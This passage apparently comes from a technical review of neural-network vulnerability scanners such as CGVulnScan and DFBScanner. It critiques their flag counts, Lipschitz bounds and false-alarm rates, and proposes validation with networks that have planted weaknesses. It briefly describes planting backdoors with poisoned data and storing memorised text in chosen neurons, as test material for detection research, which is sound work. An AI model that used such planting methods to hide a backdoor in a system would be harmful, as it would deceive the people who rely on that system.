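| MobileNetV2 | 20 | 26 | $3.79 \times 10^{21}$ | 71.3% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 69 | 109 | $9.68 \times 10^{107}$ | 87.6% |

Ranking the models by their number of adversarial flags gives the same order as ranking them by the attack's results. Harishankar deserves credit for making this comparison, but a random ordering of three models would match one time in six. The privacy flag counts also give that order, although they are supposed to measure something else. A simpler explanation is that EfficientNetV2-S has by far the most operations, so the program has more places to raise a flag.

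The attack may also have been weak. Weng and colleagues reduced an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 to 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet with only five PGD steps and the same limit of 8/255 per pixel, so a success rate of 24.1% after 40 steps looks too low. If a better-tuned attack succeeded almost every time on all three models, the flags would have no ranking to match.

The Lipschitz figure of $9.68 \times 10^{107}$ is too large to be useful. For an image with a margin of 10, it guarantees only that an adversarial change must be longer than about $7 \times 10^{-108}$. The figure is so large partly because, for convolutions, CGVulnScan uses the Frobenius norm times the square root of the number of positions in the filter, instead of the spectral norm. A convolution that copies 256 channels has a true Lipschitz constant of 1 but a Frobenius norm of 16. Ten in a row would have a product of about $10^{12}$,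 though they leave the input unchanged. The figure also ranks ResNet-50 as slightly riskier than MobileNetV2, contrary to the attack results.

Harishankar acknowledges many of these problems, including the raw counts, the small sample and the loose bound. Harishankar also describes the privacy flags as hypotheses because nobody has yet checked them against real attacks. The preprint claims only that the tool is useful for screening models before release. Even for that, a company would need to know how often the tool flags sound models, which the three-model test can't establish.

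### False alarms across many layers

Testing many layers for several weaknesses creates false alarms even when every individual test is well calibrated. Suppose an auditor tests 50 layers for three weaknesses, and each test has a 1% chance of flagging a clean layer. There are 150 tests, so if they are independent, the chance that a clean model gets at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 0.78.$$

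A clean model would get 1.5 flags on average. If a model had one weak layer and the matching test caught it 90% of the time, the auditor could expect 0.9 true flags and about 1.5 false ones, so only around 38% of the flags would be on the right layer.

Real layers aren't independent, because each one receives the previous one's output. If all 50 tests for each weakness always agreed, they would amount to three tests in total, and the chance of a false alarm would be about 3%. The true false-alarm rate could be almost anywhere between 3% and 78%, so the auditor has to measure it on clean models.

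One correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of at most 1%, each test may flag only one clean layer in 15,000. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent, but setting such an extreme threshold directly from data would take tens of thousands of clean models, and DFBScanner used 160.

A more practical method is to put all 150 results on a common scale, record only the highest one for each clean model, and set the threshold so that 1% of clean models exceed it. With 200 clean models, this estimate is rough because only two would exceed the threshold, but it accounts for how the layers vary together. Mirzaei and colleagues use a related idea in TRODO, where they set the threshold so that the largest of 50 clean scores should stay below it 95% of the time. If the scores are normally distributed, this raises the threshold from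 1.64 to 3.08 standard deviations above the mean.

### Validating a combined score

Researchers need networks with weaknesses in known locations to test whether a combined score can find them. They could plant a backdoor by freezing every layer except one and training that layer on poisoned data. For memorisation, they could store text in chosen neurons, as Chang and colleagues did. An adversarial weakness is harder to plant, but they could retrain one block of an adversarially trained network on ordinary images, as Siddiqui and Breuel did with groups of modules.

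Each of these networks needs a matching control in which the researchers retrain the same layer for just as long without planting the weakness. Otherwise, the score may reflect only the retraining. The clean controls should also include rescaled copies, and the score should rank their layers in the same order as in the originals.

Researchers need to plant the weaknesses at different depths. If 200 ten-layer networks each have one backdoor, with 20 networks for each layer, a score that always chooses the last layer will be right 20 times, the same as guessing on average. If all 200 backdoors were in the last layer, the same score would be right every time.

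Because defences can affect more than one weakness, the test networks should also cover every combination of the three weaknesses, including none. If the privacy score rose whenever a network had a backdoor, even with no increase in leakage, the auditor couldn't treat the two scores as separate evidence. Some test networks should come from unfamiliar architectures and training methods, since a mismatch of this kind caused the linear weight classifier to fail in TrojAI's round 13.

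Finally, the researchers should compare the layer scores with tests of the whole model. On the same networks, they should run a strong adversarial attack, try to reconstruct a backdoor trigger, and measure how many training examples a membership attack identifies at a low false positive rate. If those tests, or a simple count of the model's operations, identify the weak models just as well, the layer scores add nothing to detection, though they could still help choose a repair. To check this, the researchers would retrain the highest-scoring layer in some copies of a network and a low-scoring layer in others. They would then repeat all three attacks, because a repair that makes the network more robust could also make it leak more about its training data.
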